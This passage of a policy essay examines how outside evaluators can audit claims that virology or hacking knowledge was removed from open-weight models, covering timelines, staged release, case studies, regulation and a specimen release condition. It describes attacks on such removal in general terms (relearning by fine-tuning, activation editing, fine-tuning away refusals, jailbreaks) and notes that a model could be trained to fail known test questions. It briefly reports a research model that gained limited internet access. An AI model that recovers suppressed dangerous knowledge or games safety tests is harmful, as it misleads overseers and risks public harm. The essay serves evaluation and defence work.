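| 14 | earlier checkpoint | Give the developer interim findings; choose the attacks to repeat |
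| 15 | final weights | Record the hash; repeat the baseline scores |
| 16–18 | final weights | Repeat the strongest attacks; run a short relearning sweep; test whatever has changed |
| 19–20 | final weights | Write the report and let the developer correct factual errors |

Suppose again that a team takes ten working days on average to find a way to recover the knowledge. Under the split plan, the evaluators spend 11 days attacking the earlier checkpoint and three attacking the final weights. Two alternatives use only the final weights. After setup and reporting, the 20-day alternative leaves 16 days for attacks, and the six-day alternative leaves three.

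| Plan | Chance of finding a route already present in the earlier checkpoint | Chance of finding a route opened by a late change | Time the finished model waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days on the final weights | 80% | 80% | 20 working days |
| 14 days on a checkpoint, 6 on the final weights | 75% | 26% | 6 working days |
| 6 days on the final weights | 26% | 26% | 6 working days |

The split plan works nearly as well as a full month with the final weights for finding routes that existed before the late changes, and the developer waits 14 fewer days. It works much worse for routes that a late change opens. If four in five routes predate the late changes, which is a guess, finding no route under the split plan lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to about 26%. The full month on the final weights would lower it to 17%, and the six days alone to 43%.

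The 26% for late changes may be too pessimistic, because evaluators who know that the developer merged or compressed the model can test the effects of that change first. It may be too optimistic if the developer delivers the final weights late. If they arrive on day 18 and the launch date stays fixed, the evaluators have three days left for setup, attacks and the report. The agreement should therefore start the last six days when the developer delivers the final weights.

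The developer may also replace the removal method if the interim findings on day 14 show that it failed. Evaluators can then learn little about the new method from the 11 days of attacks on the old one, and the three attack days at the end are too few for a new adaptive attack.

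## What can staged access and testing after release add?

Staged access means widening access to a model in steps and testing between them. This gives evaluators more chances to recover removed knowledge while the developer can still withhold the weights. Testing can also continue for years after release. The developer can still act on a late discovery if the model is closed, but if it is open-weight, the developer can't keep the knowledge from anyone who already has a copy.

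### A recovery route found six weeks after launch

Suppose two developers use the same method to remove the same virology knowledge from similar models. One sells access to its model and lets customers fine-tune it, and the other publishes its model's weights. Six weeks later, a researcher tells both that fine-tuning on 50 ordinary biology papers brings most of the knowledge back.

The first developer can switch off fine-tuning that afternoon, so nobody new can use the attack. It can then search six weeks of fine-tuning jobs for any that resemble the attack and suspend the accounts that ran them. While it works on a better way to remove the knowledge, it can put a filter in front of the model or return customers to an older one. It can't take back answers that people have already received, and it may overlook an attacker who disguised the training data.

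The second developer can delete the files from its own page and ask other sites to do the same. If people had downloaded the model 1,000 times a day, there would be 42,000 copies by then, and 420 would remain even if 99% of the owners deleted theirs. The developer has no record of who fine-tuned the model or on what data. Some owners will have merged or compressed it and published the result under another name. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants the virology knowledge will keep the old version.

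The gap would be even wider if the route involved editing the model's activations, because anyone with the open weights could use it but customers of the closed service could not.

Publishing the weights also lets people run the model without any unlearning method that works outside them. Ren and colleagues list several such methods, including one that adds an instruction to keep the information confidential whenever a question touches the topic, one that garbles the question before the model processes it, and one that uses a helper model to adjust the probabilities of the next word. These can work in a service, where the developer controls everything around the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, evaluators have to test the files that will be released, without the surrounding service.

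### The stages open to a developer

A developer who plans to publish weights can widen access in five stages.

| Stage | Who tests, and how | What they can learn about removed knowledge | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | Staff, with the weights, the training data and the removal method | Any kind of recovery, if they look for it | Change anything, including the training data |
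| Outside evaluators with weights | A few teams, with relearning, tampering and adaptive attacks | Routes that the staff missed | Repeat the removal or cancel the release |
| Selected partners | Perhaps dozens of organisations, mostly with queries | Whether the knowledge turns up in expert work | Withdraw access |
| Public service without weights | Anyone, with prompts | Whether unusual prompts bring out suppressed knowledge | Patch the service and withhold the weights |
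| Published weights | Anyone, with any attack | Any route, given enough time | Warn people and change the next release |

Leaks are one reason to give the weights to only a few teams at first. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days into that stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). If each organisation that holds the weights has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 4% with four organisations and 40% with 50. Partners who only need to query the model can use an interface instead of receiving the weights.

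*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends auditing proprietary models during a staged release and proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Auditors might then worry less about losing access if they share unflattering results. That would help when testing claims that knowledge was removed, because the most useful result is usually one that embarrasses the developer.

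A public service attracts far more prompts than evaluators could write, and a few of them may bring out knowledge that the developer only suppressed. But prompts do not retrain the model's weights the way a relearning test does. A model unlearned with RMU could run as a public chat service for a year without most users noticing that it still held the knowledge, even though a relearning test can recover that knowledge in minutes. Running a model as a closed service for a long time therefore does not replace a relearning test.

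Even for tests that need only prompts, the public version is a poor substitute for special access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a commercial model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that usage limits may leave evaluators with too few answers for reliable statistics. Users who manage to extract dangerous knowledge may also not want to report it.

A developer could make this stage much more informative by letting the public fine-tune the model for a few weeks before publishing it. Outsiders could then run relearning tests with data they chose, while the developer inspected each job and shut the service down if one recovered the removed knowledge. The developer would still have to watch for customers who wanted the knowledge for themselves. Outsiders also couldn't use the service to edit the model's activations.

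### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it worried that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company and four outside research groups did between releases.

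Some partners signed an agreement and received the model, while others used it through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University showed readers hand-picked fake news stories written by different versions of the model. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real New York Times articles. Follow-up work found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the middle two, so releasing the largest version looked less risky than the release before it.

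Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the models produced text consistent with each ideology. The published accounts of outside testing windows from 2024 to 2026 describe no similar work, although GPT-2 was very small by today's standards and much easier to share.

Judging risk by watching for misuse also proved hard during the nine months. OpenAI monitored websites and forums and found people who showed little technical skill discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but it found no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and other well-resourced groups would be much harder to observe. Someone who restores virology knowledge in a private copy of a model is equally hard to observe, so a few months without observed misuse between stages is weak evidence that a removal has held.

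A delay also protects less if someone else releases an equivalent model before it ends. Students at two universities independently replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release. One decided against publishing after talking to researchers, but another group published a similar model. Removing knowledge has the same limit, because an attacker who can download a comparable model that still has its virology knowledge has no reason to attack the one without it.

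OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each partner, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting organisations once for access to several models. This would save working time in a removal audit because evaluators could settle most of the legal terms before the developer has a model to test.

Releasing smaller models first could also help developers test their data filtering. If a developer trains models of several sizes on the same filtered data, it can publish the smallest and let outsiders attack it for a few months. If they recover the knowledge without supplying it themselves, the filter probably has a gap, and the developer can fix the data before retraining the largest model. If they fail, that is weaker evidence about the largest model, which may learn more from the few unwanted documents that got through.

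### gpt-oss in 2025

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025. The second time, Altman wrote on X that the company needed more time for safety tests and that nobody can withdraw a model's weights after releasing them. OpenAI released the model in early August, less than a month later.

Of the major open-weight releases, gpt-oss comes closest to a test case for removed knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pre-training data, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. These details come from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the adversarial fine-tuning study that outside assessors reviewed before the release.

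The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it to solve biology problems with a web browser. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four SecureBio tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 (an open-weight model from China) with browsing. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in biology or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

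This was a serious test of what the model could do without refusals and with a browser, but it leaves mostly open whether the knowledge was removed. Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents the filter had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable. They also included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the fine-tuning data, so a later WMDP score could not have shown whether hidden knowledge had returned.

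Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without halving the biology data. The two models did about equally well on both general and biology tests. They suggest that attackers may therefore gain little, at least quickly, by giving gpt-oss more biology text. A simpler reading is that a model can learn most of what is in a large biology collection from half of it. Either way, the comparison concerns the halving and does not isolate the effect of the filter for hazardous material.

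Outsiders could not easily fill this gap. O'Brien and colleagues noted that developers who report filtering their data for safety, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, had not described their methods, how much data they removed, or exactly how the filtering changed the model's abilities. Someone with the weights can still run relearning tests on gpt-oss, but has to guess which subjects the filtering was meant to remove.

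OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models already public. Wallace and colleagues emphasized this comparison more than earlier OpenAI releases had, because developers can do so little after publishing weights. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. This argument is reasonable for one release, but it can also justify each release in a long series. If ten developers each publish a model three points better than the last, the best public model improves by 30 points even though no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

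### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 2026

Two large Chinese models went through a hosted stage in the summer of 2026. The main concern with both was hacking skill, and the precautions their developers announced did not involve removing knowledge. Both cases still show what a short hosted stage can and can't do.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company gave a group of launch partners access first and said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. They quote one observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for safety reasons. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3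 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so the delay lasted ten weekdays.

Outsiders were still reporting new findings two months later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported on 29 September that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but anyone with the weights can check the result. In late October, the security company Irregular said that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The company said this was the best result it had recorded for an openly available model.

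Z.ai's two weeks gave its partners an early look and the public some warning, but did not produce safeguards that withstood simple attacks. Stronger safeguards might not have helped for long, because an attacker with the weights can train refusals away, as the gpt-oss experiment shows, and checks on users apply only where a host enforces them. Removing hacking knowledge from the weights would have been a more durable precaution if it had worked, but it would also have made the model less useful to people who defend computer systems.

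Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

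The hosted stage let the two governments publish a warning before the weights were due for release. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again, on the same basis as other open-weight models, once it had the weights.

### Government tests of published weights

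Government evaluators have usually tested open-weight models after publication. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating foreign systems among the center's duties. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reports that the White House was preparing to add open-weight models to its voluntary pre-release tests, so government evaluators may start testing them earlier.

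CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the month it was released. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days after Z.ai published that model's weights, and NIST (2026) announced the results nine days later. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that, in its tests, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

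| Model | Weights published | Evaluator | When the evaluation came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI | within the month |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI | finished after 22 days, announced after 31 |
| Kimi K3 | due by 27 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | four days before the due date |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | CAISI | published after 20 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | published after 63 days |

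CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and had tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025.

These evaluations mostly measure what a model can do and how easily prompts get past its safeguards. NIST reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The published summaries do not describe any attempt to recover removed knowledge, and the developers do not appear to have claimed that they removed any.

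Governments would be well placed to check such a claim, because they can download the weights, fine-tune them and publish the results without the developer's permission. They may have political reasons to find fault, though. When NIST announced the 2025 DeepSeek results, it quoted the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". Such motives matter less with open weights than with a closed model, because a Chinese university or a European institute can repeat the same tests on the same files.

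### Re-testing and bounties

A removal audit goes out of date when someone invents a better attack. Published challenges to removal claims have taken four to 14 months to appear, so evaluators should expect to test a model again in the year or so after its release.

To do this, they need the version they tested before. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep access to a model after the developer has replaced it, partly so that others can repeat the results and the developer cannot report only its best runs. This is much easier with open-weight models, since anyone can keep a copy. But evaluators may still lose access to private audit material, such as the version from before unlearning and the list of what the developer removed. The audit agreement should let them use both for at least a year after release.

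Re-testing is cheap once the attack exists. At $5 an hour for a processor, running a new relearning attack for 200 steps under 150 different settings costs about $140 for a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a little over $8,000 for a dense 400-billion-parameter one. An institute could try each new attack on ten older small models for about $1,400, plus the staff time to get it working. Re-testing would make sense whenever a new attack succeeds against a released model's removal method.

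Bounties can bring in people the evaluators would not have thought to hire. OpenAI offered $500,000 in a contest to find new flaws in the smaller gpt-oss model after publishing its weights. To test a claim that knowledge was removed, the organisers would need to keep the test questions private and repeat each winning attack on a control model.

The prize also has to match the difficulty of the search. If a team costs $3,000 a day and needs 40 days on average to find a route, its expected cost is $120,000, so a $20,000 prize will attract only people who think they can find an easier route. If nobody claims the prize, the organisers should publish how many teams entered and what they tried, because an unclaimed prize is hardly evidence if only three people tried to win it.

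A bounty for recovering the removed knowledge is more useful before the weights are published than after, because the developer could still withhold them if someone succeeded. Entrants could use a fine-tuning interface instead of the weights themselves.

### What a late finding can still change

Warnings are the quickest response. The developer can withdraw its removal claim so that companies building on the model stop relying on it. Deciding how much detail to publish is harder. People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually keep quiet until the developer has issued a fix, but no fix can reach every copy of published weights. Delaying publication still gives hosts and defenders time to prepare. A sensible compromise would be to announce that the removed knowledge can be recovered, give the full method to a government institute that can reproduce it, and publish the details later.

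Defenders can then prepare for people having the knowledge. Companies that make DNA to order could screen more strictly for the viruses concerned. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected cybersecurity defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models became widely available. Defenders may need much longer to prepare for biological threats, since they can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update.

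Hosting companies' decisions matter more for large models than for small ones. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many people would use such a model through a hosting company, which could add filters, block fine-tuning or stop offering it. A 6.9-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and fits on a good home graphics card, so its users can easily run it themselves.

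The developer can also change its next model. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 59 days after publishing the weights of GLM-5.2. At that pace, an evaluator who finds a problem in three weeks can still influence the next release, but one who takes six months may be three releases late. An attacker who wants particular knowledge can keep using the version that still has it, even though users tend to move to newer models.

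### The case for publishing weights

Most of the evidence on whether removal works comes from models whose weights outsiders could study. Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, and Ataee and Triantafillou could not have run their relearning attacks through a chat interface. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models and code so that others could test them. They argue that open weights let researchers find and fix flaws in systems that most researchers could not afford to build.

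Outsiders can also study open weights without the developer's approval, as Irregular did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and publish what they find. The contracts for most pre-release tests of closed models give the developer a say over publication. Outside safety, researchers can adapt a published model to languages that have too little text to train one from scratch, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes.

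These are strong reasons to publish some models, but they do not mean every developer has to publish its most capable model straight away. Much of the research on removal has used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. A developer could publish a small filtered model, an unfiltered control and a description of the filter, then wait to see whether anyone breaks the removal before publishing a larger version. Researchers would have less to work with in the meantime, and a method that holds up in the small model might still fail in the large one. The developer would also have to wait more than a year to cover the time published challenges have taken so far, and by then its larger model might be several generations behind.

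## Can a release be made to wait for the audit?

A developer can promise to hold a model back until outside evaluators finish an audit, and a government could require it to. None of the main rules in the EU or the United States requires developers to wait for an audit of whether knowledge was removed. The rules contain weaker commitments, which are easy to mistake for a condition of release.

Suppose evaluators have 20 working days to test an open-weight model, and on day 19 they recover virology knowledge the developer tried to remove. If the only rule is a minimum window, the developer can publish the weights on day 21. If the developer must also consider the findings, it has to read the report and perhaps explain why it disagrees, but it can still publish. If release is conditional on the audit, the developer can't publish until the evaluators finish, and a well-written condition also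 specifies what happens if the model fails.

### The EU's 20 business days

The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

Developers who sign the code promise evaluators enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The 20 days are an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, but the right length depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. Evaluators who face an unfamiliar unlearning technique could therefore argue for more than 20 days, and a developer who wanted only a standard benchmark could argue for fewer.

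Signatories to the code don't have to use outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The code makes release conditional on the developer's own risk assessment, not on an audit. Signatories promise to release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks (large-scale risks such as biological attacks) are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they have to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The developer doesn't need the evaluators' agreement, but it does in effect have to consider their findings. It must tell the EU's AI Office whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision,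 and pass on any report they have made available.

The AI Office normally gets the developer's full report by release day. It can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the report up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim version explains why the risks are acceptable. Thousands of people could download an open-weight model before the full report arrives.

For removed knowledge, the code's rules on testing safeguards may matter more than the number of days evaluators get. Signatories have to test a safeguard more thoroughly when their decision depends more on it, and the tests have to include attacks such as fine-tuning. If a developer decides a model is safe to publish because its virology knowledge is gone, it has to test that removal thoroughly. Its evaluators also have to match the skills of likely attackers, who can fine-tune any open-weight model, and it has to leave a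 safety margin in case the tests missed something.

The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and holding back the weights at first. They don't include unlearning, though it could count as an emerging method. Even the entry on filtering gives the example of text that teaches a model bad behaviour rather than dangerous facts.

Many models used in research on knowledge removal are too small for any of this to apply. The code covers models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations by the 6ND rule, roughly a five-hundredth of that threshold.

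EU officials may soon be able to check larger models themselves. Draft rules would let the Commission use a developer's model weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access its employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. That access would be enough to run a relearning test. But the right to inspect a model would not by itself require the developer to delay its release until the result is in.

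### AEF-1 and the American rules

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, treats 20 business days as often necessary, but only for substantially novel systems. It recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users will be able to fine-tune the model, as they always can with open weights. SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it, tests pre-release versions as close as possible to the ones the developer will deploy. It had 15 weekdays between first access and its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which would be five short of the 20 if that model counted as substantially novel. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 can turn down a rushed job or publicly report the shortfall, but the standard gives it no power to stop a launch.

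American federal policy sets a maximum, not a minimum, for the government's early access to a model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The public launch may come later than the release to partners.

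Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer who gave evaluators the full period would just reach the EU's figure, but the terms would also allow a developer to give them three days.

The order is mainly about hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities, so a model that knew a lot about virology but was poor at hacking might not be covered. The order also rules out using this part of it to require licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so agencies cannot make the scheme a condition of release.

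The framework that followed in August 2026 exempted open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. The White House has since been preparing to add them, according to the PYMNTS report on its testing plans. Even if it does, testing will still be voluntary and have no minimum length.

State laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its risks. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar, requiring safety plans and incident reports. Neither law gives evaluators a minimum number of days, requires a release to wait for them, or addresses removed knowledge. Provisions of both apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, so a small laboratory could publish a filtered open-weight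 model without meeting them.

| Rule | Minimum window | Duty to consider findings | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days, as an example | Yes; the developer explains how outside findings affected its decision | Yes, but based on the developer's own view of the risk |
| AEF-1 | Often at least 20 business days for novel systems | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | No; a maximum of 30 days | No | No |
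| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No, only disclosure | No |

### What developers held back in 2026

Developers delayed or restricted their own work several times in 2026, which suggests that waiting is commercially possible. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the second pause and a new review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

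That review could include a removal audit. OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that its models are safe. If the case for an open-weight model relied on the model's lack of virology knowledge, reviewers could withhold approval until outside evaluators had tried to recover that knowledge. OpenAI has not announced such a requirement. Its postponements of gpt-oss in 2025 gave it more time for safety tests, but it chose the new dates itself.

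Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

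Of these measures, the pause on general release is the closest to a release condition, because it depends on a result rather than a date. But Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, and filters don't remove knowledge from a model. Neither company announced a measure that makes a release wait for an audit of whether knowledge was removed.

Amodei's essay also proposes new legislation built on risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems, and controls on the overall pace of progress. Under one proposal, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would apply to use inside the company, so it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing weights.

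In June, Amodei called for rules like those for aircraft, under which the government would block or reverse the release of a model that fell short of high safety standards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly proposes that the government should be able to block or deter deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. A law of that kind could make publication depend on a removal audit. Regulators can ground aircraft already in service, but they would have to block a model before its weights were out, because they couldn't recall copies that thousands of people had downloaded.

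### Agreeing on the claim and the effort

Besides an agreed claim and pass criteria, a workable condition needs an attack budget, the amount of expert time and computing power the evaluators will use. An audit can't prove that no attack works, so without a budget it has no natural end. Cybersecurity certification already uses this idea. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes EN 17640, a European standard for evaluating computing products in a set amount of time. A removal audit could work the same way, and a pass would mean that a known amount of effort failed to bring the knowledge back.

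The right budget depends on the attackers. Three evaluators working for 20 days provide 60 person-days. The EU code's rules on protecting unreleased weights from theft describe outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Over three months, ten people would provide about 630 person-days, more than ten times as many as the audit. Stealing weights is a different job from restoring knowledge, but the comparison gives some idea of how much attacker effort regulators already take seriously.

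A developer that knows the questions in a fixed test could also pass it without removing the knowledge, by training the model to get those questions wrong or by removing only the facts they cover. Private questions make this much harder. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme that tests submitted models on data it keeps out of every model's training set, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Evaluators can do the same with relearning attacks by publishing the general types in advance and choosing the exact settings and training texts afterwards.

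Passing the audit should not fully protect a developer from legal liability. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with strong agreement in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A developer that stayed liable for failing to take reasonable care after passing would have a reason to fix a weakness it knew about, even if the agreed test had missed it.

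### Who decides, and by when

Someone other than the developer has to decide whether the model passed. But if the developer chooses and pays the evaluators, it can look for lenient ones, or hire several teams and publish only the best result.

Take a model with a recovery route that evaluators need ten working days to find on average. In a 20-day audit split between two versions of the model, they spend 11 days attacking an earlier checkpoint and three attacking the final weights, and the other six go on setup and reporting. They miss a route that was already in the checkpoint about 25% of the time, and one opened by a late change about 74% of the time. If four in five routes predate the late changes, the overall chance of a miss is about 35%. If the developer quietly hired three independent teams, the chance that at least one would find nothing is

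$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^3 \approx 0.73$$

A developer could therefore get a clean report for a flawed model nearly three times in four. To prevent this, the developer should name its evaluators publicly before they start, and the contract should let them publish a failing result as freely as a passing one. New evaluators should also receive the attacks that worked in any earlier audit of the same model.

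A shared fund would weaken the financial link between developers and evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The industry's Frontier Model Forum would gather the founding members and supply the first money. The fund would help most if it also picked the evaluators, rather than leaving that to the developer. Even then, companies that supplied all the money might favour a fund that rarely upset them, so it would need public money or outsiders on its board.

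Evaluators could, however, hold up a launch through caution, slow work or a shortage of staff. A team doing only 20-day audits could complete about 12 in a year of 250 working days, so a developer might wait longer for a free team than for the audit itself. The developer should book the evaluators before training ends, and the release condition should set them a deadline.

A review can have a deadline without forcing an approval, as in drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most standard applications for new drugs within ten months and on priority ones within six. If it misses the date, the company still can't sell the drug. A major late addition to the application can extend the review by three months. Similarly, a late change to a model should restart part of an audit.

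The comparison with drug approval fails in other ways. A drug company spends years on trials before the review begins, so the regulator mostly checks existing evidence, while evaluators of a removal claim have to produce much of the evidence themselves within the deadline. Anyone with a model's weights can also retrain it, but patients can't change a drug's composition. And a developer can't recall released weights the way a regulator can take an approved drug off the market. The case for holding back an open-weight model when a deadline passes is therefore even stronger than it is for a drug, but the developer also needs some way forward if the evaluators never finish.

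### A specimen condition

The condition below is for an open-weight model with seven billion parameters whose developer claims to have removed virology knowledge by unlearning. The time and computing figures are for evaluators who already have their code and questions ready.

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer has removed an agreed list of virology topics, and the attack budget is not enough to recover them |
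| Versions | An earlier checkpoint on day 1; the final weights on day 15, at every precision the developer will publish; a hash for each |
| Attack budget | Three evaluators, 20 working days and 2,000 processor-hours, including 150 relearning runs of up to 1,000 steps, ten runs of 300 million tokens and at least one adaptive attack |
| Failure | After any attack, the model scores above 30% on 900 private four-option questions and at least five points above a control model after the same attack; a repeat run confirms the result |
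| What counts as finished | The evaluators have run every agreed attack, repeated the strongest on the final weights, and shown that their code recovers knowledge from a model with unlearning that is known to be weak |
| Who decides | The evaluators; a government institute named in advance settles disputes within five working days |
| Time limit | 20 working days, with the last six starting when the final weights arrive; late evaluators get five more days, then a reserve team gets ten |
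| After a failure or missed deadline | The weights stay unpublished; the developer can repeat the removal and start a new audit, offer the model only as a service, or withdraw the claim and ask the institute to agree that the model is safe to publish with the knowledge in it |
| What is published | Before day 1, these terms and the evaluators' names; by release day, the result, hashes, access, staff time and types of attack; instructions for a working attack go only to the developer and the institute |

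The 30% pass mark allows for some lucky guesses. On 900 questions, a model that guesses every answer scores above 30% only about 0.03% of the time. If the audit's 150 runs are independent, though, a clean model has about a 4% chance of exceeding 30% in at least one of them and failing, so the condition requires a repeat run. With only 150 questions, a guessing model would almost certainly exceed 30% in at least one of the 150 runs.

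The same pass mark also tolerates some knowledge. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$0.25 + 0.75k$$

A score of 30% implies that the model still knows about 6.7% of the answers, or 60 of the 900, and is guessing the rest. Those 60 could include the facts that matter most to an attacker. The developer and the evaluators should therefore agree on a short list of critical facts and test them separately with questions that require written answers, so that a model can't do well by guessing letters.

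The control could be one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which are public and about the right size. A control with the same design and training data as the audited model would be better, but the developer would have to train it from scratch.

The agreed relearning runs would use about 230 of the 2,000 processor-hours, leaving the rest for adaptive attacks and repeats. At $5 an hour, the full allowance costs $10,000. If the team costs $3,000 a day, its 20 days add $60,000. New private questions might add about $45,000, judging by what WMDP cost per question, though evaluators could reuse them while they stayed secret. The total, about $115,000, is small for a major developer but a lot for a university group. A dense 400-billion-parameter model would need about 13,000 processor-hours for the agreed runs alone, or $65,000, and the audit would probably take longer than 20 days.

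For a filtered model, the evaluators should shift more of the budget to the long runs. They would also need the filter's rules and a way to search the training data.

The condition limits how long evaluators can hold up the release. Once the developer has delivered the final weights on time, the original team and the reserve team can take no more than 35 working days in total, including the original team's extension, or 40 if there is a dispute. The release can be delayed much longer if the model fails the audit, because the developer may need several attempts to remove the knowledge.

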